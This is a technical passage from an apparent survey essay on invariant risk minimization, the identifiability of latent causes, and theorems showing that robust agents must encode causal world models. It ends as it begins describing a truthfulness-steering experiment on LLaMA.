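The best weight stays the same across environments only when X₁ is the sole predictor. When X₂ is the sole predictor, its best weight is its covariance with Y divided by its variance, or 2σ²/(2σ² + 1). This weight rises with σ² because noise then makes up a smaller share of X₂'s variance.

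ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives the prediction 0.0625·X₁ + 0.9375·X₂. This has a much lower training error than predicting from X₁ alone, with a mean squared error of 0.92 instead of 10 in the first environment and 0.96 instead of 20 in the second. But in a new environment with σ² = 0.1, the ERM prediction has an error of 0.88, while the prediction from X₁ has an error of only 0.1. If someone sets X₂ to a million, the ERM prediction rises to about 937,500, while the prediction from X₁ does not change.

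The IRMv1 penalty rules out X₂ here. For a prediction aX₁ + bX₂, the derivative in an environment is

2 · {σ²[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b²}.

In a single environment, this is zero along a curve of values for a and b, which includes that environment's best weights for X₁ and X₂ together. It is zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the expression in square brackets and b² are both zero. Then b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1, and the error term is smaller at a = 1.

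This works only if the penalty is strong. The ERM prediction has a squared derivative of only about 0.34 in each environment, and its total error is 1.9, compared with 30 for the invariant prediction from X₁. The invariant prediction therefore has a lower IRMv1 loss than the ERM one only if λ exceeds about 41.

Invariant causal prediction fails on this example. The errors of the correct prediction have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the method rejects X₁. Minimizing the worst error across the training environments also fails. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the environments' errors, and the resulting predictor still gives X₂ a large weight.

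### The Colored MNIST experiment

To test IRM on a neural network, Arjovsky and colleagues modified MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The network must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape alone predicts the label with at most 75 per cent accuracy. Each digit is also coloured red or green. The colour agrees with the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test environment.

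Colour is therefore the better predictor during training but very misleading at test time. ERM reached 87.4 per cent accuracy in training and 17.1 per cent on the test, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. IRM reached 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent on the test. A network given only grey digits scored 73.0 per cent on the test, so IRM had removed most of the effect of colour, even though no one had specified colour as the feature to ignore.

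However, IRM's training data recorded which environment each image came from, and the environments differed in exactly the feature that the model needed to ignore. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can also look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. If colour had agreed with the label 85 per cent of the time in both training environments, colour would have met the invariance condition as well as shape does, and predicted the label better.

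### How IRM can fail

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs. In their model, the label influences two groups of Gaussian features. The first group has the same relation to the label in every environment, while the second group, the environmental features, has a relation that varies across environments. The observations are a function of both groups.

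When that function is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more environments than environmental features, apart from rare coincidences. With no more environments than environmental features, some predictor that relies on those features also satisfies the invariance condition and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

For example, suppose there are two environmental features, each with variance 1, and two training environments. For a positive label, the features have means (3, 1) in the first environment and (1, 3) in the second. For a negative label, the signs are reversed. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum has mean 4 or −4 in both, with the same variance, so IRM would accept the sum as invariant. In a new environment with means (−3, 1), the sum would have mean −2 for a positive label, so its relation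 to the label would be reversed. A third training environment with means (3, 3) would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because its mean there would be 6 or −6.

The linear theorem requires at least 101 environments when there are 100 environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that with too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy the condition and still have lower classification error than the best invariant predictor, if those features are informative enough. An earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues also requires the number of environments to grow with the number of dimensions. Two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a comparable result for nonlinear representations.

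For nonlinear functions, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but is not. Near the training data, its representation contains only the invariant features. Elsewhere, it also contains the environmental features, and the classifier uses them as ERM would. The share of training examples that reveal the difference shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features. With 1,000 such features and a typical choice of the theorem's constants, it is about 3 in 100 trillion, so no realistic training set would contain any. The IRM penalty for this predictor is correspondingly small.

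In an environment far enough from all the training environments, this predictor behaves like ERM on nearly every input. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is also strongly reversed there, its error rate can exceed 97 per cent. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that the IRM objective would hardly penalize it, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that reliable generalization requires training environments that roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM should work about as well as IRM.

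*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows a related failure in practice. The invariance condition compares only representations that occur in more than one environment, so a network can satisfy it by giving each environment its own representations. In a modified Colored MNIST, 90 per cent of the images in one training environment belonged to the first class, and 10 per cent in the other, and colour helped to reveal the environment. A representation that recorded only the environment would predict the class with 90 per cent accuracy without violating the condition. IRM's test accuracy fell sharply once colour became more informative than shape, and balancing the classes did not solve the problem.

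IRM can also fail when a network is large enough to memorize its training data. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that when the total training error is small, the IRMv1 penalty must be small too. A network could therefore classify most cows by their background, memorize the few cows on beaches, and keep both the error and the penalty small. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, suggests that ordinary training often leads to this kind of solution.

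### DomainBed and the case for IRM

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, compared it with ERM and other methods in a 2020 benchmark called DomainBed. Each method trains on several collections of images and is tested on one left out of training. Yoshida and Slavakis cite DomainBed as evidence that IRM methods often fail to beat well-tuned ERM, and Lopez-Paz now calls the evidence for IRM's superiority limited. He attributes this to the difficulty of the optimization problem and the small amount of information in each label.

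*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) partly defends invariant risk minimization (IRM). If the full input has the same relation to the label in every environment, and only the mix of inputs changes, empirical risk minimization and IRM approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data, so IRM should have no advantage. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that many human-labelled data sets fit this description, because annotators judge an image the same way wherever it comes from.

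But if some of the input is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM remains biased even with unlimited data, as in the example with X₂. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM can get arbitrarily close to the correct predictor, although their bound requires about sixteen times as much data to halve the distance. It also assumes that the number of environments grows with nᵖ, for n input dimensions and a polynomial of degree p, so many environments are still needed. Their experiments on four variants of Colored MNIST agreed with the theory. IRM did much better than ERM in the three variants with hidden causes or effects of the label, and neither was clearly better in the fourth.

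To make better use of the available environments, Yoshida and Slavakis later modified the IRMv1 penalty to simulate environments more extreme than those in the training data. Their v-IRMv1 penalizes differences between the environments' penalties, while their mm-IRMv1 concentrates on the worst case. The table gives their test accuracies in per cent on two artificially coloured data sets and two collections of ordinary images, PACS and VLCS.

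| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 59.0 |

The large gains over ERM are all on the coloured data sets, where the experimenters built in a shortcut and varied its strength. On PACS, ERM has the highest accuracy, and the differences on VLCS are small.

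The variants also still need environments that differ enough. In a simulation similar to the worked example, Yoshida and Slavakis measured how far the learned weights on the causes of Y were from their true value of 1. As the two environments became more alike, the mean squared error of these weights rose from 0.49 to 1.42 for IRMv1 and from 0.22 to 1.01 for mm-IRMv1, which is no better than setting them all to zero.

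Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead let the strength of the penalty adjust during training. One version had higher average accuracy than IRM in recognising smiles (79.5 against 76.3 per cent) and in classifying land cover from satellite data (66.7 against 64.7 per cent). It also had a lower mean squared error in predicting house prices (0.34 against 0.46). The comparisons do not include ordinary training (ERM), so they do not show whether either method improves on it.

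The most favourable recent evidence concerns the original IRMv1. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* on three text data sets, each with three kinds of shortcut. The shortcuts were effects of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or arose from the way the examples were selected. In all nine cases, IRMv1 beat ERM by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points when the shortcut reversed at test time. It did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data like the training set, because it ignored a shortcut that still works there.

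Grunenwald and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify professions from real biographies, in which gender and profession are correlated. They chose the biographies so that gender matched the profession's stereotype in 99 per cent of them in one environment and 80 per cent in the other. They reversed the correlation for the test. Average accuracy across ten pairs of professions was 43 per cent with ERM and 79 per cent with IRMv1.

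The benefit was smaller when the shortcut had some meaning of its own. On film reviews with actors' names added, IRMv1 with a strong penalty raised accuracy from 57 to 67 per cent when the names were misleading, but it lowered accuracy from 76 to 72 per cent on reviews without added names.

Even so, the experimenters had constructed the environments to expose each shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues describe earlier work on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which using naturally occurring genres as environments helped little. IRM did better when the environments differed in how common a known bias was. The disagreement with DomainBed is therefore smaller than it looks. IRM can remove a shortcut whose strength varies between labelled environments, but in ordinary collections of data the shortcuts that matter often do not vary in this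 way.

### What invariance leaves open

Even when IRM succeeds, it does not make the representation unique. Arjovsky and colleagues show this themselves when they explain why IRMv1 fixes w at 1. If both Φ and w could change, training could shrink Φ and enlarge w by the same factor. The predictions would stay the same, but the penalty they were considering would approach zero. More generally, for any invertible map Ψ,

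w∘Φ = (w∘Ψ⁻¹)∘(Ψ∘Φ).

Any network split at a layer has this same freedom, and the invariance condition does not remove it. If w is optimal for Φ in every environment, the adjusted classifier is also optimal for Ψ∘Φ in every environment, because the predictions are identical. Unlike the theorems about hidden causes, IRM places no restrictions on the latent variables that could rule out Ψ∘Φ.

Fixing w at 1 removes the freedom only for the final prediction. In IRMv1, Φ is the whole network and its output is the prediction, so the penalty leaves the coordinates of the inner layers as free as before. The invariance condition also does not determine how much information a representation keeps. A representation could include a coin flip unrelated to anything else and still satisfy the condition, since the best classifier would give it zero weight in every environment.

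An invariant feature also doesn't have to be a cause of the target. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all the environments they allow if and only if it uses only the target's direct causes. But those environments include every permitted intervention on the other variables, and training covers only a few of the environments. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the label causes even the invariant features, and IRM can still select them because that relation is the same in every environment. The misleading sum of two environmental features also passed the test in both training environments, although it was not a cause of the label and may not correspond to any human concept.

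The text experiments show especially clearly that selecting information differs from fixing a representation. Grunenwald and colleagues used a pretrained language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and kept that model unchanged. ERM and IRMv1 trained only the weights of a final linear layer. Both classifiers therefore received the same representation of each text, and the gains of up to 58 points came entirely from the final layer's weights.

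## What an agent must know to cope with many environments

Another group of theorems assumes that an agent already does well in many environments. These theorems show what the agent must have learned, whatever its architecture or training method.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. "Learned" here means that anyone who observes how the agent's decisions respond to the changes can reconstruct the model from those decisions.

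### Regret and local interventions

In the theorem, the environment is a set of variables connected by a causal graph. The agent may observe some of them before it makes a single decision, and a utility function then scores the result. A policy is a rule for choosing the decision from what the agent observes. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best possible policy. If a right guess is worth 1 and a wrong guess 0, an agent that guesses right 75 per cent of the time has a regret of 0.05 when the best policy guesses right 80 per cent of the time.

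Local interventions create new environments. Each changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant, adding 3 to it, or swapping 0 and 1. Richens and Everitt exclude interventions that make one variable depend on another in a new way, because telling whether these would create a causal loop requires already knowing the graph. They do include mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random. An example is a treatment that cures a disease in 60 per cent of patients.

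Optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects the spread of the utility but never its average. If the policies have regret of up to δ, they determine the graph and probabilities approximately, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

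### How a change of decision reveals a probability

A small example from Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, shows how the reconstruction works. Variables A and B can each be 0 or 1, and B influences A. The probability that A is 0 is 0.7 when B is 0, and 0.1 when B is 1. The agent sees neither variable, but it learns of any intervention. It then guesses A, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An observer who knows this scoring rule but not the probabilities can proceed as follows:

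1. Set B to 0. The agent guesses that A is 0.
2. Find an intervention that reverses the best guess, in this case setting A to 1.
3. Mix the two, using the first intervention with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q.
4. Vary q and record where the agent's guess changes.

In the mixture, A is 0 with probability 0.7q, so 0 is the better guess when 0.7q is above 0.5, or when q is above 5/7. The observer sees the guess change at q = 5/7 and divides 0.5 by 5/7 to get 0.7. If the observer sets B to 1 instead, the agent guesses 1 and the second intervention sets A to 0. The guess then changes at q = 5/9, and dividing 0.5 by 5/9 gives a probability of 0.9 that A is 1. Setting B to 1 raises the probability that A is 1 from 0.3 to 0.9, so B must be a cause of A.

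To behave like this, the agent must know more than how often A and B occur together. Suppose that B is equally often 0 and 1, and that the same frequencies arise because A causes B rather than the reverse. Changing B would then not affect A, which would still be 0 in 40 per cent of cases, so the agent should guess that A is 1 even after someone sets B to 0. No single rule is best in both worlds, so an agent that does well must somehow have the causal direction right.

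In larger graphs, the procedure starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works upstream, using the probabilities already found to calculate the next ones.

Regret makes the point at which the decision changes less precise. An agent with regret of up to 0.05 could change its guess anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the observer's estimate could be anywhere between 0.67 and 0.74 instead of exactly 0.7. Doubling the regret roughly doubles this range. If B changed the probability of A only from 0.70 to 0.68, the observer could not tell whether B had any effect. The reconstructed graph can therefore miss weak causal links, though it never contains false ones.

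Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables. Their simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse of its two decisions was within the regret bound. With a bound of 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the decisions, the procedure found the correct causal structure in about 90 per cent of the environments. So the agent does not have to be close to perfect, at least when there are only two variables and a random guess at the structure would be right half the time.

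### What the theorem assumes

The calculation above works only because the observer knows how the agent scores its guesses. If a correct guess of 0 were worth twice as much as a correct guess of 1, a change at 5/7 would imply a probability of 0.47 instead of 0.7. More generally, an observer can infer what an agent expects from its decisions only if they know the agent's goal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the theorem takes the utility as given and fixed, but training can leave an agent's goal ambiguous.

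Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision does not affect any other variable that matters to the utility. This assumption holds for labelling a photograph but not for driving a car. They expected that it could be dropped, and Ceriscioli and Mohan have since dropped it. In their version of the example, the decision influences B, but setting B by hand overrides that influence, so the procedure still works. Their result requires the observer to know in advance which variables the decision directly affects and how, and the agent to be exactly optimal. Their later paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), identifies conditions under which one robust agent's decisions are enough to work out the best policies for all the other agents in the same environment.

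The assumption about the set of shifts is much harder to accept, because the agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including the hidden ones. Even the two-variable example involves infinitely many environments, because q can take any value between 0 and 1, while the Colored MNIST experiment had two training environments. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer shifts must still have some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

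The theorem also does not guarantee that training on many environments will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt themselves conclude that if the training data fit both directions of a causal arrow equally well, no training method can ensure good decisions in environments where the direction matters. The theorem therefore cannot replace the identifiability results in the argument about variety, because it shows that success requires causal knowledge but not whether the training data can supply it.

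The agent in the theorem also receives a description of each intervention. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to discover such changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt argue that the description only makes the task easier, so an agent that copes without it must know at least as much. This is correct, but such an agent may not exist. In the example, the agent sees neither variable, so it could not adapt to an intervention without being told about it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that rely only on their own experience, and concludes that any information about the environment must then be in their memory.

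The observer chooses the variables, which is the most important point for the question of concepts. Someone who asks about schooling and income will recover causal relations between them. Someone who divides up the world differently will ask about different interventions, and may recover a different graph from the same agent. Neither graph shows which variables the agent would use, if it uses any. Friedl and colleagues similarly assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the environment, and they admit that without this assumption, even defining an honest answer becomes difficult. It is unclear how an agent could honestly answer a question about something that has no counterpart in its model.

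### New goals demand less than new environments

A related theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions and can always see which state it is in. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. They show that the transition probabilities, the chances that an action in one state leads to another, can be worked out from the agent's choices.

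The observer again looks for the point where the agent's decision changes. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a door succeed 70 per cent of the time. Before making 100 attempts, it must commit to either at most k successes or more than k. A competent robot would choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. Its choice would change near k = 70, so the observer can infer the success rate from where the change occurs.

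For an agent that achieves goals of up to n subgoals at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in a transition probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7 and n = 101, this error bound is 0.065 for an optimal agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often. Long goals therefore require an accurate model even from an agent that frequently fails. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.01, the optimal agent's error could be as large as 0.014, so the agent need not know that the transition is possible.

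The theorem doesn't hold for agents that only pursue immediate results. Their choices can show that one action is more likely to work than another, but not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal choices of this kind put no limits on any single transition probability.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee. Even so, the recovered model's average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goal length that the agent could handle well on average.

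Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that good average performance is enough, even for agents that choose partly at random. The proof treats each choice as a bet. If one side of a bet wins 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, an agent that picks the wrong side with probability w loses a fraction 0.75w of the success it could have had. An agent that loses at most 3 per cent therefore picks the wrong side at most 4 per cent of the time. Nayebi extends this reasoning to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that their memories must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different bets.

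Coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment, as Richens and colleagues show by comparing the two theorems. Suppose a boiler's state consists of its pressure and the reading on its gauge. To reach any desired state, an agent only has to know how each action changes the two together. It doesn't need to know whether the pressure moves the gauge or the gauge moves the pressure, and it generally can't work this out from the transition probabilities. But if someone jams the gauge, the agent does need to know which moves the other. So a model that learns to pursue a thousand goals in one unchanging world may still lack causal knowledge that it would need if the world's mechanisms changed.

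Nayebi adds a limit on what we can infer from either kind of success. For example, if two drugs each cure half of all patients, an agent could choose perfectly between them for every goal without knowing whether they cure the same patients or different ones.

### What behaviour leaves open about the inside

Two agents playing the earlier guessing game could have very different internals. One might store the probabilities 0.7 and 0.1 and an arrow from B to A, and calculate its guess each time. The other might store only a table of decisions, with entries such as "for a mixture of setting B to 0 and setting A to 1, guess 0 if q is above 5/7". The observer recovers the same causal model from both because they make the same guesses, even though the second agent has no internal quantity that stands for the probability of A.

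A complete table for a realistic environment would be too large to store, so capable agents probably use something more compact. But this conclusion depends on storage being limited, which the theorems do not assume.

The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* therefore calls the term "world model" misleading. It compares the result to the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which derives a utility function from consistent choices without showing that anyone calculates with one. Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own theorem, which proves that the policy encodes a model but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Part of the disagreement is about words, because people now use "world model" for many different things, as Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Some would include a policy that contains a model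 only implicitly.

Other evidence comes from looking inside the network. Richens and Everitt describe a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found the state of the board in its activations, and when they altered that state, the predictions changed to match. Such methods usually rely on a probe, a small model trained to read some quantity from the activations. Richens and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the probe, whereas their own method needs only the agent's choices. But a probe may find knowledge that the agent fails to act on.

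Nayebi comes closest to a result about internal representations. The result assumes minimality, roughly that agents keep no unnecessary distinctions. Any two agents whose regret approaches zero must then distinguish the same situations, up to an invertible recoding. This is a form of statistical identifiability, but it leaves a very large ambiguity and covers only the distinctions that the goals test.

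If a network encodes information differently in one layer and its later layers undo the change, its decisions stay the same in every environment, and so does the causal model that an observer recovers from those decisions. Success across many environments can force two agents to agree on how schooling affects income, even if no direction in one agent's activations means the same as the corresponding direction in the other's.

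## Whether a broad training corpus counts as many environments

Premise 1 is that a broad corpus supplies many environments that differ in useful ways. Web text and images do come from many sources. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes foundation models (general-purpose models pretrained at scale and then adapted) as premised on extracting patterns that stay stable across contexts. But the theorems about hidden causes require more than a change of source. The learner must know, or be able to infer, which environment an observation came from. The same mixing function must apply in every environment, the mechanisms behind the latent variables must change separately enough to tell apart, and the environments must overlap in the latent states they can produce.

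### A web corpus against the requirements

Developers usually shuffle documents from all sources before training and give the model no source labels. When Arjovsky and colleagues proposed IRM, they objected to shuffling because it hides how a pattern changes from source to source, which is the evidence of whether the pattern is stable. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the background matches the animal in 80 per cent of photographs from one country and 90 per cent from the other. An equal mixture would show only the 85 per cent average, without the difference between the countries.

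However, shuffling reorders whole documents but not the words within them, so a model can often infer a document's source from what it has already read. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues appeal to this idea in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024), citing *Context is Environment* (Gupta and colleagues, 2023). The inference can be quick. Suppose a model sees 100 labelled photographs from one of the two countries, and 90 of the backgrounds match. If both countries were equally likely at the start, the odds are now about 39 to 1 in favour of the second.

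Ordinary training rewards the model for using this information to refine how it relies on the background. The model can now put the chance of a match at about 90 per cent instead of 85, which lowers its average error. IRM would use the same information to discard the background. Context can therefore replace a missing environment label, but ordinary training still lacks IRM's rule for using that label.

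Labels may not be necessary for recovering hidden causes. In *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023) describe earlier theorems that don't require labels if the latent variables follow a mixture of distributions. They add that it is unclear how well this works with the approximate training methods used in practice.

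A shared mixing function is harder to find on the web. English and French reports of the same event use different words, and a photograph and a cartoon of the same cow have different pixels. Treating language or style as another latent variable would restore a single mixing function, but it would break the overlap requirement, because the language variable would almost never take the value "English" in a French newspaper.

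Overlap matters because the proofs divide the density of a latent state in one environment by its density in another. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that almost every latent state has positive density in every environment. Two general newspapers might come close to meeting this assumption, but a medical journal and a recipe site do not, since each contains texts that the other would never publish.

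Web sources also differ in many ways at once. An encyclopedia and a discussion forum differ in topics, authors, tone and purpose. Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem allows such changes, but it assumes linear relations and still leaves some variables mixed with their causes. If two properties change together in every source, the data alone can't separate them. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes that no method can disentangle two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions.

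The same paper tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. Those trained on a large natural corpus matched known concepts about as well as those trained on smaller, purpose-built data. Ordinary text apparently varies these concepts independently enough for autoencoders to find them, although the comparison changed only the autoencoders' training data, not the language model's.

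### The multitask scaling argument

Training on more tasks is another way to narrow the possible representations, and it doesn't require dividing the data into environments. Huh and colleagues argue that each data point and each task adds a constraint on the model, so fewer representations can satisfy them all. They link this to Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that challenging goals have fewer solutions than easy ones.

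Part of the argument is simple logic. A model that does two tasks needs a representation that is good enough for both. Adding a task therefore cannot enlarge the set of suitable representations, but it may leave the set unchanged, because a new task that depends only on information the old tasks already required rules nothing out.

Adding tasks can shrink the set of representations that work for all of them without reducing it to one, because a model can perform equally well with any recoding that its later layers can undo. If those layers are powerful enough, even an image's raw pixels are a competent representation for every task. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to converge partly because the best representation is more likely to be among those available to them, but recodings that fit the data equally well would tie for best.

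Restricting the later layers makes the argument much stronger. Suppose each task has a linear final layer, so the prediction for task t is wₜ·h(x), where h(x) is a shared representation with d coordinates. Chen and colleagues prove that if two such networks make the same predictions on d tasks with linearly independent weights, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map, provided the representation varies in all d directions. This holds because d predictions give d linear equations, which are just enough to solve for h(x).

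With two features z₁ and z₂, the tasks z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ constrain the representation as much as any number of linear tasks can. A third task, 2z₁ + z₂, equals 1.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second, so any network that can do the first two can do the third by changing only its final layer. The same is true of every other linear task on these features.

### Tasks that each use only a few features

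*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) removes the remaining linear ambiguity by assuming that each task depends on only a few features, which differ from task to task. If a task's answer is z₁, a final layer that receives z₁ and z₂ needs one nonzero weight. If it receives z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ instead, it needs two, each equal to one half. Requiring the final layer to be as sparse as the true relation therefore rules out the second representation. The change in which features matter has the same effect as the change in variances that ruled out the rotated axes in the earlier examples.

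Their theorem recovers the features up to order and scale. Unlike most theorems about hidden causes, it allows any dependence between the features and does not require them to determine the input. But it assumes infinitely many tasks, all with the same range of possible inputs. It also assumes that, for each feature, the tasks that do not use it together use all the others.

The weights must also vary across tasks. Suppose there are three features and three kinds of task, with answers z₁ + z₂, z₂ + z₃ and z₁ + z₃. A representation made of these three sums needs only one weight per task, whereas the original features need two, so choosing the sparsest weights would recover the sums instead of the original features. If some tasks instead had answers such as z₁ + 2z₂, the sums would need three weights and the original features would still need two. A "feature" in this theorem is whatever makes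 the tasks sparse, so if the tasks people care about did depend on sums, the method would be right to return sums.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on 3D Shapes, a collection of computer-generated scenes with known factors, using tasks created from random sparse combinations of those factors. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the method recovered the factors well even when they were strongly correlated. A comparison method that used ICA did much worse in that case, because ICA assumes the factors are independent. However, the results depended on the strength of the penalty, which cannot be chosen by accuracy on held-out data because entangled representations can predict equally well.

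Sparse classifiers were also tested on photographs from miniImageNet. At about 30 per cent sparsity, their accuracy on new tasks was similar to that of ordinary classifiers. This doesn't show that sparsity recovered the right features, because the true factors behind these photographs are unknown.

The number of tasks is another obstacle. Chen and colleagues report that experiments with this kind of method used more than 100,000 tasks. They reduce the number by assuming that some latent variables cause a task's target, that the others are effects of it, and that which variables are causes and which are effects changes between tasks. Under this assumption, they identify the latent variables up to order and scale, rather than only up to a linear transformation. IRM would discard the target's effects as shortcuts, but this method uses them to help identify the latent variables.

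Predicting the next word of varied text involves many tasks, and many of these may depend on only a few features. But ordinary training does not require the final layer to be sparse. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, cannot replace a sparsity requirement because rotations leave that sum unchanged. For example, a single weight of 1 incurs the same penalty as two weights of about 0.71.

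### Concepts as filters on the data

Rajendran and colleagues aim to recover a chosen set of concepts, rather than every hidden cause, from data collected in a particular way. They argue that there may be far too many hidden causes, and that these need not be quantities people can interpret.

In their definition, a concept is a linear map A on the latent space, and an observation with latent vector Z has the concept with value b if AZ = b. The simplest case is an atomic concept, or atom, which is a single direction a whose value is a·Z. If redness is an atom, all images with the same redness lie on one flat slice of the latent space. "Small and dark red" combines two atoms, size and redness.

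An environment is a filtered version of a base dataset. To collect dark red objects, for example, someone might take a large set of photographs and keep those that look dark red. Because such judgments are imprecise, the filter keeps an observation with a probability that falls off as a bell curve around the chosen value b. The density of latent states in the filtered data is then proportional to

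p(z) · exp(−(a·z − b)² / 2σ²),

where p is the density in the base dataset and σ measures the imprecision. Filtering is easier than intervening because it only selects from what already exists. It also resembles how parts of the web come about, since a site about one subject is a selection from everything people write.

Under the theorem, n atoms need at least n + 2 environments (the base dataset and n + 1 filtered ones), and this number is typically enough. Learning five concepts in a latent space of 1,000 dimensions would take about seven datasets, whereas methods that recover the whole space need about 1,000. The environments determine the atoms' values up to order, scale and a constant shift, but leave everything outside the chosen concepts undetermined.

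The proof compares densities, as before, so that the mixing function cancels. With one atom z and σ = 1, the log ratio of the base density to a filtered density is (z − b)²/2 plus a constant. This gives the distance between z and b but not which one is larger. A second filter removes that ambiguity, so one atom takes three datasets, the base and two filtered ones. If the two filters have b = 2 and b = 5, subtracting the second log ratio from the first cancels z² and leaves 3z plus a constant.

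For several atoms, the log ratios are quadratic polynomials. The proof uses their minima to work out which datasets filter on which atoms, so the learner need not know this in advance. Taking derivatives then gives linear equations that force any two models of the data to agree on the atoms. These equations have a unique solution only if the datasets are diverse enough. For every two atoms, for instance, some dataset must filter on the first but not the second. All filters on the same atom must also be equally precise, or the squared terms do not cancel. A simpler version of the theorem allows different precisions but needs 2n + 1 datasets.

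In simulations with two to four concepts and three to eight latent variables, the learned values explained at least 94 per cent of the variance in the true values. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) drops the bell-curve assumption and other assumptions about the form of the concepts. Its method also recovered simulated concepts better than a baseline.

These results come closer to supporting premise 1 than the theorems about interventions do, because a corpus contains many selections and few experiments. But the theorem assumes that concepts are linear in the latent space, and it recovers only the concepts that the filters use. On the web, editors, moderators and recommendation algorithms do the filtering, and many sites select on dozens of properties at once. The atoms that such data determine could include popularity with advertisers but not honesty.

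### The truthfulness experiment

Rajendran and colleagues then apply their framework to LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They assume that training has already fixed its representation up to a linear map, because they consider the training data of powerful language models diverse enough to essentially satisfy the theorem's conditions. The experiment therefore assumes premise 1 and does not test it.

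They start from inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues had developed to make a model more truthful without retraining it. The method takes pairs of true and false answers to the same questions, computes the difference between the model's activations for each pair, and averages these differences into a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations pushes the model towards true answers. The framework suggests that averaging helps because each difference contains accidental changes in other concepts as well as the change from false to true. If the questions are varied, the accidental changes should mostly cancel.

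Any weighted average should have roughly the same effect, so Rajendran and colleagues give more weight to pairs whose questions resemble the one the model is answering. They can compute this average efficiently by using a matrix instead of a fixed vector. The table shows their results on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions on topics such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The last two columns measure damage to the model's ordinary predictions, so lower is better.

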